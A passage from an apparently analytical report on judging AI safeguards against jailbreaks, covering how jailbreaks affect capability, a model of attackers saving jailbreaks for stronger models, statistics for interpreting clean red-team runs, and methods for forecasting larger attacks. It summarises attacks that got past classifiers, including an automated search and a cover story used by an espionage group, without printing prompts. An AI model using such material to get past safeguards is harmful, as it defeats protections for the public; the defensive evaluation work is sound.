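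The new result is consistent with the 2025 claim, since Haiku's loss of a third is the kind of penalty the earlier research described. But the size of the loss depends on the model as well as the jailbreak, so a figure measured on an older model will probably be too high for its successors.

Averages over 28 jailbreaks also include many that an attacker would never use. Zhu and colleagues tested the jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers on 25 harmful biology requests, and most almost never got through. One elaborate cipher got through between 52% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, but reduced the model's ability by about a third. The automated search that had broken Sonnet 4.5's classifiers got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced ability by less than 5%. Attackers without that search method may still have to choose between evading the classifiers and getting a good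 answer. The search method largely avoids this tradeoff, but it uses up queries and accounts.

Long tasks might be an exception. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 that lacked the usual refusals, a subset of the jailbreaks cut performance on agentic tasks by an average of 40%. Small errors may build up over many steps, although the researchers didn't test that explanation. Many documented cyber operations consist of long tasks. But the 2025 espionage group got past the model's safeguards with a cover story rather than a cipher, and jailbreaks without ciphers lowered multiple-choice scores only slightly for any model above Haiku.

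Multiple-choice questions about harmless science are also an imperfect stand-in for months of laboratory work, in which one wrong detail can ruin the result. The penalty could therefore be larger in practice, but nobody has shown that it is. This evidence supports Zhu and colleagues' recommendation that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

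### Holding back the best jailbreaks

An attacker with a strong jailbreak might also save it for a better model. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that developers may overestimate their safeguards because they see only the attacks people are willing to reveal today.

The essay compares two effects of waiting. The jailbreak may stop working, because the developer improves its filters or someone else reports the method. Suppose the chance that it still works halves every h months. Meanwhile, models improve, and the essay assumes that a working jailbreak gains one unit of value each time capability doubles, which takes t months. If using it today is worth 1, the expected value of using it after d months is

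2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

Waiting pays as long as the value grows faster, in percentage terms, than the chance of survival shrinks. The growth rate is 1/(t + d) per month and the rate of shrinkage is (ln 2)/h. Setting them equal gives the best wait,

d = h/ln 2 − t

or zero if this is negative. The essay takes t to be 4.3 months, the doubling time that the research organisation METR finds for the length of task that AI models can complete.

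| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.35 |

In the model, an attacker whose jailbreak has a 12-month half-life does best to wait 13 months, even though the jailbreak will more likely than not have stopped working by then. Waiting six months gives a value of 1.69 and captures about three quarters of the gain from waiting 13. So even if the model is right, many attackers might not wait the full 13 months.

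The result depends heavily on h, the half-life, which nobody has measured for secret jailbreaks. The essay mentions an estimate of about five years for undisclosed software flaws, but software doesn't usually get new learned filters every few months. The half-life also depends on whether the attacker has a specific jailbreak text or a method for generating new ones. The search that broke Sonnet 4.5's classifiers in November 2025 also worked on the later Opus 4.6 when Zhu and colleagues reran it to generate new text, so a method like that could keep working after any single jailbreak it produces has stopped.

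The half-life is meant to include the chance that a rival finds the same jailbreak. If developers' improvements imply a half-life of 12 months and rivals' discoveries imply another 12, the combined half-life is six months, and the attacker's best wait drops from 13 months to 4.4. A constant half-life treats the risk from rivals as fixed, but that risk should grow over time, because better models will probably attract more attackers and strengthen automated searches. A rival who robs the target first can also make a jailbreak worthless even if it still works.

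The essay acknowledges that the assumption of linear value is just as fragile. If the attacker's profit can never more than double, the best wait is 4.3 months, because waiting longer gains nothing. If the profit doubles every 4.3 months, an attacker with a 12-month half-life should wait forever, which is absurd. METR also measures the length of tasks, not the profit from a crime. For cyber tasks, UK AISI estimated in 2025 that the length doubled about every eight months, and using eight for t reduces the 13-month wait to about nine.

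A bigger problem is that the formula allows only one use of the jailbreak. An attacker could use it now and, if nobody notices, again later. Suppose the first use is noticed with probability q. With a 12-month half-life, using it now and trying again in 13 months is worth 1 + (1 − q) × 1.90, compared with 1.90 for waiting. Using it now is better whenever q is below about 53%. Waiting makes sense mainly for attackers who expect to be caught immediately, or who want to save the jailbreak for one large operation.

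Few of the attackers in the documented cases seem to have been that patient. Criminals used stolen keys for new attacks soon after getting them, and Boko Haram wanted answers for its current operations. But people holding back a jailbreak don't appear in misuse reports, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that they don't exist. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but doesn't identify one.

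The essay also argues that, even without a stockpile, attacks may get stronger because skilled hackers who see little use for today's models may start attacking them once the models are good enough to help. Both arguments predict stronger attacks after a major release, so a surge alone wouldn't show which was right. A previously unknown jailbreak would be better evidence of stockpiling if an attacker used it within hours of a release and it also worked on the previous model.

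## What follows when a red team finds nothing, or fixes what it finds?

A developer can't see the jailbreaks that attackers keep secret, so it has to judge its safeguards by what its own testers find. Sometimes they find nothing, as when none of FAR.AI's 1,000 random candidates was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is censored, meaning that the test ended before any success, so it shows only that a success takes more effort than the testers spent. When testers do find jailbreaks, the developer fixes them, but attackers may have different ones.

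### A thousand failures in a row

Suppose that a share p of the candidates in FAR.AI's pool would work against a model. The chance that n random candidates all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The limit is therefore

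p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, it puts the share of working candidates below about 0.3%.

If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the 95% upper limit on the share that are universal jailbreaks is about 0.3%. If the share were that high, another 1,000 random candidates would include a universal jailbreak with 95% probability. The same holds for a clean test of any size, because the upper limit is defined as the share at which such a test comes out clean only 5% of the time. A clean test therefore can't rule out that repeating it would very probably find a jailbreak. To bring the upper limit low enough that an attacker with 1,000 candidates would have only a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

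FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so a share of 0.3% would mean roughly 300,000 working jailbreaks. The true number could also be zero, since the rule gives only an upper limit.

The rule assumes that each try is an independent draw from the pool the attacker will use. FAR.AI's random candidates come close to meeting this assumption for an attacker with the same building blocks. Trying 1,000 wordings of one idea is closer to running a single trial. The expert's 500 failed attempts give a limit of 0.6% only for further candidates that the same expert would choose in the same way.

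The limit also depends on the judges detecting a success. If FAR.AI's procedure detected only half of the true universal jailbreaks, the limit would double from 0.3% to 0.6%. The 23.6% miss rate that Timm and colleagues measured comes entirely from responses by Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also labelled 200 responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by hand but found no real successes, so they could not measure how often the judges miss one on a well-defended model.

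The test also can't rank two models that both score zero. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same limit, but one might have a true share of 0.2% and the other none. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also scored zero, so the test can't show whether the newer models are harder to break. Testers can learn more if they record how close each attempt came to succeeding, not just whether it succeeded.

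### Forty hours without a break

Engineers faced the same problem with software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much anyone can conclude from a period of failure-free running. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate. For an observer who starts with practically no opinion about that rate, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

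t₀ / (t₀ + t)

On these assumptions, if a red team attacks a model for 40 hours without breaking it, the model has a 50% chance of surviving another 40 hours of similar attack, a 9% chance of surviving another 400 and a 1% chance of surviving another 4,000. For a developer to be 95% sure that the model would survive the next 40 hours, the red team would first have to attack it for 760 hours without breaking it.

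An even chance is lower than the chance of a repeat succeeding under the rule of three, which could be as high as 95%. This is because the rule of three uses the highest success rate that the test leaves plausible, while Littlewood and Strigini average over all the rates that might be true. They note that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten.

A developer may object that it knew a good deal about its safeguards before the test began. The full formula allows for this. In its simplest version, prior confidence counts as b extra hours of clean running, and the chance of surviving another t hours becomes

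(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

A developer whose initial confidence is equivalent to 1,000 clean hours of testing would put its system's chance of surviving 40 hours of attack at 96.2%. After 40 clean hours, it would put the chance of surviving 40 more at 96.3%. Nearly all of that assurance comes from what the developer already believed, so that belief needs good evidence. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, which is evidence for a more pessimistic starting belief.

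Developers sometimes point to earlier models that held up behind similar safeguards, as Anthropic did when its testers attacked an older model in place of Fable 5. Littlewood and Strigini also have a formula for this kind of argument. If a method has worked in all n past uses, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes in a row give 86%, or a one-in-seven chance of failure. Even that estimate assumes the new case is like the old ones, and they point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

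These figures apply only to more of the same kind of attack. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production classifiers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives the classifiers roughly even odds of surviving another 1,736 hours from a similar crowd. Those odds don't apply to the automated search that beat that model's classifiers, because the crowd wasn't using it. Attackers also learn and share techniques, so their success rate probably rises over time, which makes the formula optimistic.

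### What the $14,200 figure means

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests, and estimates that finding one by random search would cost more than $14,200 on average for each model. The estimate multiplies the cost of testing one candidate by the average number of candidates an attacker would test before finding one that works. Because they had no successes to count, Timm and colleagues used three, the upper limit that the rule of three gives at 95% confidence. The resulting figure is a lower bound on the average cost of random search.

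Timm and colleagues describe it as something stronger. They put 95% confidence on the claim that, if a universal jailbreak exists, no attacker will find it for less than $14,200. But an average cost isn't a minimum, because some attackers get lucky early. If random search costs C on average, the chance of success by the time an attacker has spent x is about

1 − e^(−x/C)

The table applies this with C at $14,200.

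| Amount spent | Chance of having found a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| $730 | 5% |
| $5,000 | 30% |
| $9,800 | 50% |
| $14,200 | 63% |
| $42,500 | 95% |

If working jailbreaks are as common as the bound allows, nearly two thirds of attackers would succeed for less than $14,200, and an attacker with $5,000 would have a 30% chance. About 5% would succeed for $730 or less. If working jailbreaks are rarer, attackers would have to spend more, and if the pool contains none, no amount of money would be enough.

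The figure also doesn't seem specific to either model. It appears for every combination of model and domain in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It stays the same whether the attacker first screens each candidate on eight requests or runs the full 103-request test on every one. The formula includes each model's price and the number of requests per candidate, so it should produce quite different figures in these cases. The $14,200 is probably a common ceiling that the researchers applied to all of these cases.

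Where FAR.AI did find jailbreaks, its cost estimates depend heavily on how the attacker searches. The typical cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro is $285 if the attacker screens each candidate on three requests, and $3,300 with no screening. But the models ranked in the same order at every setting, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

The $14,200 bound covers only static attacks by someone who already has FAR.AI's tools. The adaptive search that beat Sonnet 4.5's classifiers required months of research and about $330 in queries. So the bound is not a minimum cost for breaking a well-defended model when the attacker can choose any method.

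### A defender with ten thousand times the resources

Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that fixing the flaws testers find helps less than one would expect. In his example, a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. The attacker, Paddy, tests for 1,000 hours a year. The defender, Brian, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

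If each of a million bugs takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, testing turns up one bug per 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's bug. Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from the stated rates, and the corrected figures make the argument stronger. After ten years, Paddy has found about ten bugs and Brian just under 10% of the million. The chance that Brian has found all ten of Paddy's is less than one in ten billion.

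Paddy does so well because he can use any bug, while Brian has to find the particular ones that Paddy has. With a million bugs, finding any bug is a million times easier than finding a given one, and Brian has only ten thousand times as many hours as Paddy. Anderson also considers a case where only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs 100 volunteers to keep finding one that matters each year, which is still a small fraction of Brian's effort.

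A developer that blocked jailbreaks one at a time would be in Brian's position. About 6.3% of FAR.AI's random candidates succeeded on Grok 4.5, which suggests that more than six million of the possible combinations would work.

Anderson mentions two solutions that apply here. A single fix may remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler could if half of them were the same kind of memory error. Or the designers can make the critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all of its bugs.

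### When some bugs are easier to find

Anderson's example makes every bug equally hard to find, which is very unfavourable to Brian. In Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software*, the bugs differ. A bug that causes a share ε of tests to fail survives t tests with probability e^(−εt), and while it survives it adds ε to the program's failure rate. Suppose the bugs are spread evenly across orders of magnitude of ε, so that their density is k/ε for some constant k. Adding up their contributions after t tests gives

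∫ (k/ε) · ε · e^(−εt) dε = k/t

As testing continues, each bug's chance of surviving falls exponentially, but the failure rate of the whole program falls only in inverse proportion to the amount of testing. Testers therefore have to do ten times as much work to make failures ten times rarer. Many exponentials also add up to a power law when requests of unequal difficulty are attempted repeatedly.

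Real programs can do worse than this. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

These diminishing returns look discouraging, but they improve Brian's position against Paddy. Easy bugs turn up first, and Brian has already removed the ones that Paddy would probably stumble on. If Brian has tested for D hours and fixed everything he found, and Paddy then tests for A hours in the same way, Paddy can expect to find

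k · ln(1 + A/D)

bugs. Take k to be 100, which means that each tenfold increase in testing exposes about 230 bugs. With 1,000 hours against Brian's 10 million, Paddy can expect 0.01 bugs a year, or one a century. In Anderson's version he found one every year.

So a defender who searches harder can win if the attacker searches in the same way, but attackers often don't. Brady and colleagues note that a test team's results describe only the part of the program it focuses on. When they developed software, a team soon reached diminishing returns, and then another tester took over and quickly found important bugs. They recommend having different testers work in parallel. By the same reasoning, a developer whose red team has stopped finding jailbreaks may learn more from giving the model to a new team than from giving the old one another month.

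### Do two searchers find the same flaws?

Several researchers have measured how often independent people find the same software flaw. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, and for both, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. (An earlier version of the paper had given higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted automatic duplicates and repeat reports from the same person.)

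In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a rare private collection of more than 200 working exploits for flaws that the software's makers had not yet fixed. They measured how many of these flaws other people also found and made public.

| Period | Share of the collection that others disclosed |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.9% |
| One year | 5.8% |
| All 14 years | 40% |

The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant predictor of how long an exploit would last among features such as the type of flaw or the platform, though the collection may have been too small to reveal one.

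The rates differ partly because the studies compare different people. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that two parties reported to the same developer, and people who report flaws often look in similar places. Ablon and Bogart compared private exploit builders with the public, and suggest that the two groups look for different flaws and use different techniques. Their comparison is closer to that of a secret attacker with a red team.

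Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises two objections to their figures. The first is that the collection is small and may be unusual. The second is that it shows how often flaws become public, whereas critics of government secrecy mainly want to know how often a rival finds the same flaw and keeps quiet. The second objection matters less to a developer, who wants to know whether its own testers will find what an attacker has. Even so, the public's discoveries are only a rough substitute for those of a dedicated red team.

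When overlap is low, an attacker with several methods keeps most of them after the defender fixes what testers find. Suppose an attacker holds ten flaws, and the defender finds each one independently with the same probability. At the one-year rate of 5.8%, the attacker has a 55% chance of keeping all ten. Even at the 14-year rate of 40%, the chance of losing all ten is only about one in 10,000.

The overlap between two teams' findings can also give a rough idea of how many jailbreaks remain. Suppose one red team finds 20 jailbreaks, another finds 15, and three are the same. The second team found 15% of the first team's jailbreaks, so if it also found 15% of all jailbreaks, there are about 100 in total. This estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

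More computing power is a poor substitute for a different approach. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two programs that look for flaws by feeding software large numbers of semi-random inputs. They tested almost 300 open-source projects, using more than four years of processor time. A tester with twice as many machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but finding each further flaw in the same amount of time takes exponentially more machines. If every doubling added five flaws, a defender with 1,024 times as many machines as the attacker, or ten doublings, would find only 50 more.

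This result means that once a developer has fixed the flaws that are easy to find, an attacker with the same tools has to look for ones that are harder to find. But if the developer leaves a known flaw open, an outsider can find it again with little effort.

### Is a jailbreak like a software bug?

Overlap rates for software may not carry over to jailbreaks. A developer's change to a hosted model's safeguards reaches every user at once, while software owners can take months to install a repair. Attackers on a hosted service also have to send their jailbreaks through the developer's systems, which gives the developer a chance to notice one that its testers never found. Both differences should shorten the life of a jailbreak that someone is using, but they do much less about one that an attacker is saving for later.

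The biggest difference between fixing a software bug and fixing a jailbreak may be what the fix removes. A programmer can correct the line of code that causes a bug, but a developer that trains a model to refuse a reported jailbreak, or trains a filter to catch it, hopes that the model or filter will also recognise similar ones. The fix can block a single text or a whole class of methods, and the developer may not know which.

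Timm and colleagues designed their test around this problem. They expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because developers block the ones that circulate widely, so they rebuilt most of them around the same underlying mechanism. The rebuilt candidates produced dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results show that well-known mechanisms still worked on two leading models in July 2026, but not how much the rebuilding helped, because Timm and colleagues didn't run the original texts for comparison.

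The two versions of Grok tested are an example of how narrow an improvement can be. Ten of the expert's 500 candidates were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. By the rule of three, zero out of 500 puts the new rate below 0.6%, compared with 2% before, so the improvement is probably real. But in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more overall on Grok 4.5. This is consistent with the developer having strengthened its defences for biology while the same methods still worked elsewhere, although the counts alone aren't enough to tell what it changed.

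A method for finding jailbreaks can also keep working after particular jailbreaks stop working. The search that broke Sonnet 4.5's classifiers worked again on Opus 4.6, and UK AISI expected the methods behind the jailbreaks that OpenAI had blocked in GPT-5.6 to keep working too. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* adds that very common jailbreaks sometimes work on new models, though it gives no figures.

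Attack methods can transfer between companies' models. Timm and colleagues found that some building blocks raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. One developer's fix doesn't protect competitors' models unless those competitors learn about the method. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its results before publishing.

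There is also evidence that broad fixes work. Two models withstood all 1,500 candidates, a result Timm and colleagues credit to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They report that the current safeguards are much more robust than earlier versions. These layers are the closest thing to Anderson's compiler, since a filter on the model's output can catch harmful content whichever jailbreak produced it. But the models' zero scores came from a test without adaptive attacks, so the layers may block known static methods but leave others open.

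A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the system for a long time afterwards without a failure. For a language model, hours of testing that found nothing before a change to the safeguards therefore don't fully count as evidence about the changed version. Developers often make such changes just before release, and outside testers may never get to check them, as happened with GPT-5.5.

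When testers get to check a fix, resending the reported jailbreak is the easiest test and the least informative, because the developer has probably trained the safeguards on that text. New variations on the same method would show whether the fix covers the whole class of attack, and a new search by different people could reveal whether the fix introduced other weaknesses.

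## How can testers forecast attacks larger than they can run?

A red team that makes 100,000 queries before a release has to extrapolate from its results to estimate what outsiders might achieve if they make a hundred million afterwards. Researchers have tested ways to extrapolate to larger numbers of queries and repeated tries, which a program can count. To extrapolate to more human effort, red teams would have to borrow methods from medicine, software testing and ecology.

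### The failed queries that came closest

When 1,000 queries all fail, the rule of three treats them as identical. But a query that fails once may succeed occasionally if repeated, and some queries would succeed far more often than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method that uses these differences to forecast how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set will be.

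1. Estimate p, the probability that a query produces the harmful answer, for every query in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. It is −2.63 for one in a million and −2.22 for one in 10,000.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
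4. Extend the line. If the model will receive n queries after release, find the score that only one query in n should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose testers run 1,000 queries and fit a line to the results. On that line, one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000, so the score rises by about 0.41 for every tenfold increase in queries. If the line continues, the best of 10,000 queries should have a p of about 0.2%, and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%. The best query in the test would almost always fail, but an attacker who found the best of 100,000 could expect it to work about once in 60 tries.

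Using a straight line assumes that the highest values follow a pattern called the Gumbel. This is one of three patterns that extreme-value theory gives for the highest values from a wide range of distributions. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel, and many, but not all, of their measurements roughly follow it.

To check the forecasts, they had a Claude model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Anthropic models, they used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten.

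The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of these misses probably matter little in practice, because the forecast and actual probabilities are both tiny. Larger tests reduced the typical error, from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 20 with 1,000.

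Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a developer can calculate directly from the model. In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key detail. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest p would exceed one half.

Besides the worst query, many queries that each look safe can be dangerous together. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

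A red team could also use the forecasts to decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to predict whether a cheap attacking model or a more expensive one would find the better query for the same money. The forecasts were correct 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

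The method assumes that attackers don't adapt and that later queries come from the same source as those in the test. An attacker who invents a new technique violates both assumptions, and the line no longer describes the queries being sent. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the line to real traffic after release, which would help once that traffic includes the new technique. They also never extended a forecast beyond about a thousand times the size of the test, so going from 100,000 queries to 100 million would be at the limit of what they checked.

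For this kind of forecast, a red team has to record an estimate of p for each query, not just whether the query was blocked. The team can avoid much of the sampling by stopping early on queries whose p is clearly not among the ten highest.

### More tries on the same requests

A different forecast concerns a fixed list of requests. If 100 tries on each request break 60% of the list, how many would 1,000 break? Feng and colleagues answer this with the Beta distribution, the flexible curve for how p varies across requests. They count the successes in 100 tries on each of 159 requests and find the parameters a and b that make those counts most likely. Their preferred forecast then starts from the measured success rate at n tries:

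ASR(N) = 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^a

With 60% broken after 100 tries and a = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%.

A simpler method puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated tries. Its forecasts are too low because a request with no successes in 100 tries gets a predicted success rate of zero for any number of tries. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the simple method missed the true rate at 1,000 tries by 12 percentage points on average, and the Beta method missed it by 1.7. For random alterations on GPT-4.1-mini, the simple method gave 77% and the Beta method gave 89%, while the measured rate was 93%.

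The method works with fairly little data. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose only from 1.7 points to 2.9. Feng and colleagues also used the method in reverse, taking results from 200 tries per request to estimate how many tries it would take to succeed on 95% of the requests. Their three estimates missed the true figures by 4%, 12% and 19%.

Nine of the twelve forecasts for 1,000 tries were too low, by up to six points. Biroli's model of jailbreaking would predict this, because its exponent rises with the number of tries, while the Beta method holds the exponent fixed. Biroli fitted a rival curve with five parameters to results from 100 random alterations per request, then forecast the share of requests that would survive 10,000 alterations. On two Qwen models, the rival curve's forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for a Beta fit.

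That is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but the forecast saved no queries. Biroli had sampled 300 answers to each alteration, or 30,000 per request, three times the number of tries in the forecast. Biroli also excludes attacks that build on earlier refusals.

Such a fit makes a model look easier to break than it is if it leaves out the requests that never break. Biroli keeps them in as censored results. Dropping them would have raised the estimated typical chance of success per try against one Llama model from 6% to 13%.

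Zhang and colleagues tried the Beta method in July 2026 and abandoned it. On two of their three main models, about 80% of requests had not broken in 100 tries. A Beta distribution gives every request at least a small chance of breaking, so they added a separate group of requests with no chance. Even then, the fit for a Llama model gave a success rate of 55% at 100 tries, where they had measured 67%. It forecast 64.5% for 1,000 tries, less than the attack had already achieved in 100.

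Zhang and colleagues attribute the forecast error to a mixed list of requests, in which some succeed on nearly every try and the rest only rarely. That doesn't explain the result on their Gemma model. Only 22 tries succeeded there, spread over 15 requests, so no request can have succeeded more than eight times in 100 tries. The Gemma forecast may not have been wrong, since it predicted 9% at 100 tries, and the first run measured 15% but a second measured 8%.

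The fitting procedure may have contributed to the problem, since Zhang and colleagues used a simpler one than Feng and colleagues did. But Feng and colleagues' preferred formula would not have revealed the problem, because it starts from the measured rate at 100 tries and so always matches that measurement, however badly the Beta curve fits.

### Two populations that match for 100 tries

A curve that fits every measurement can still give a bad forecast. In population A, the chance that a single try succeeds varies across requests according to a Beta distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 50. In population B, tries never succeed on half the requests, and each try on the other half has a 1.87% chance of success.

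| Tries per request | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 30 | 21% | 22% |
| 100 | 42% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 50% |

A red team that stopped at 100 tries and plotted its success rate could not tell A from B, even though a persistent attacker would break nearly everything in A but at most half of B.

The number of successes on each request gives more information than the curve. Out of 1,000 requests, about 48 in A would break five or more times in 100 tries, compared with about 20 in B. A team that stops trying a request after its first success loses this evidence. With a list of only 100 requests, the expected numbers are about five and two, and chance could easily hide the difference.

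Success counts from a short test also can't distinguish a request that is impossible to break from one that is just very hard, and that difference can greatly change a long-run forecast. Suppose each request in the unbreakable half of B actually had a one in 10,000 chance of success per try. The success rate after 100 tries would be 43% instead of 42%, but after 10,000 tries it would be 82% instead of 50%.

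The remedy that takes the least effort is to make more tries on a few of the unbroken requests. If the team picked ten at random and made another 900 tries on each, it could expect to break about six in A and one in B. This would take 9,000 queries, slightly fewer than the original test of 100 requests. The results would settle which forecast is better for 1,000 tries, though a forecast for 10,000 would still be partly a guess. The red team needs to record the number of tries and successes for every request, including those with no successes, and when and why it stopped.

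### Hours that end without a break

Hours are harder to extrapolate than queries because people learn, get stuck and stop working. Survival analysis can account for testers who stop before they succeed, just as it accounts for patients who are still alive at the end of a medical trial.

Suppose five testers attack a model separately. Three break it, after 8, 12 and 30 hours. One stops after 20 hours without succeeding, and one is still trying when the test ends at 40 hours. If the success rate is constant, the best estimate is three successes in 110 hours of work, or about one every 37 hours. Averaging only the three successful times gives about 17 hours, which is too low because it leaves out the 60 hours spent by the other two testers.

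The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the chance that a tester is still unsuccessful after a given time, without assuming a constant rate. Each time a tester breaks the model, the method takes the share of active testers who still haven't succeeded, then multiplies these shares together. Four of five remain unsuccessful after the break at 8 hours, and three of four after the one at 12. By 30 hours only two are still trying, and one of them succeeds. The product is 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2, so a tester has an estimated 30% chance of still being unsuccessful at 40 hours. The method gives no estimate beyond that point, so the red team has to assume a curve to forecast further. With a constant rate, the chance of lasting 100 hours without a break would be about 7%.

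When breaks are rare, the time spent finding one can be far shorter than the constant-rate estimate. In the bounty on Anthropic's production classifiers, the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to discover, but the constant-rate estimate is one per 1,736 hours of work, nearly 60 times as long.

Both methods assume that testers who leave would have been no less likely to succeed, if they had continued, than those who stay. If they leave because they have run out of ideas, the estimates overstate how easy the model is to break.

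The rate of successful attacks may also not be constant. In *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) drew on experiments in which students attacked a university computer system, and proposed that an attacker goes through three phases. In the learning phase, successes are rare because the attacker doesn't yet know enough. In the standard phase, the attacker applies known methods and succeeds much more often. In the innovative phase, known methods have run out and the attacker has to invent new ones, so successes become rare again. The times between breaches in the standard phase were consistent with a constant rate.

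If attacks on language models go through similar phases, a forecast depends on which phase the test reached. A one-day test with beginners may end while they are still learning, and the forecast will then underestimate the risk from longer attacks. If experts quickly work through known jailbreaks, the forecast will predict later breaks too early. When a model already blocks the known methods, nearly all the useful work happens in the innovative phase, which produces few successes to fit a curve to. Results from students attacking a 1990s computer system are also weak evidence of how long that phase lasts for a professional team today.

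Analysts can account for skill by treating it as a multiplier on the break rate. For instance, they might estimate that previous experience with jailbreaks triples the rate. But a common rule of thumb is to have about ten breaks for each characteristic included in such an analysis, and most red teams of strong models have far fewer. Pooling results from several tests would help if the teams recorded the same things: each person's active hours, the time of every break, when and why each person stopped, relevant experience, and whether each successful method was already public. They would also need to record every change to the safeguards, because timing has to restart after each one.

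### Counting methods like species

Testers cannot tell from the number of queries or hours spent how many different ways of breaking a model remain. Ecologists face a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistical methods to fuzzing (automated software testing with generated inputs).

The central idea is that rare discoveries carry most of the information about what is still missing. If n inputs have produced f₁ kinds of behaviour exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input produces a new kind is

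f₁ / n

If S kinds have appeared so far, f₂ of them exactly twice, an estimate of the total number is

S + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁² / (2f₂)

Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library for a week and treated each path through the program as a species.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | About 5,090 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
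| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Estimated total paths | About 6,370 | About 5,200 |

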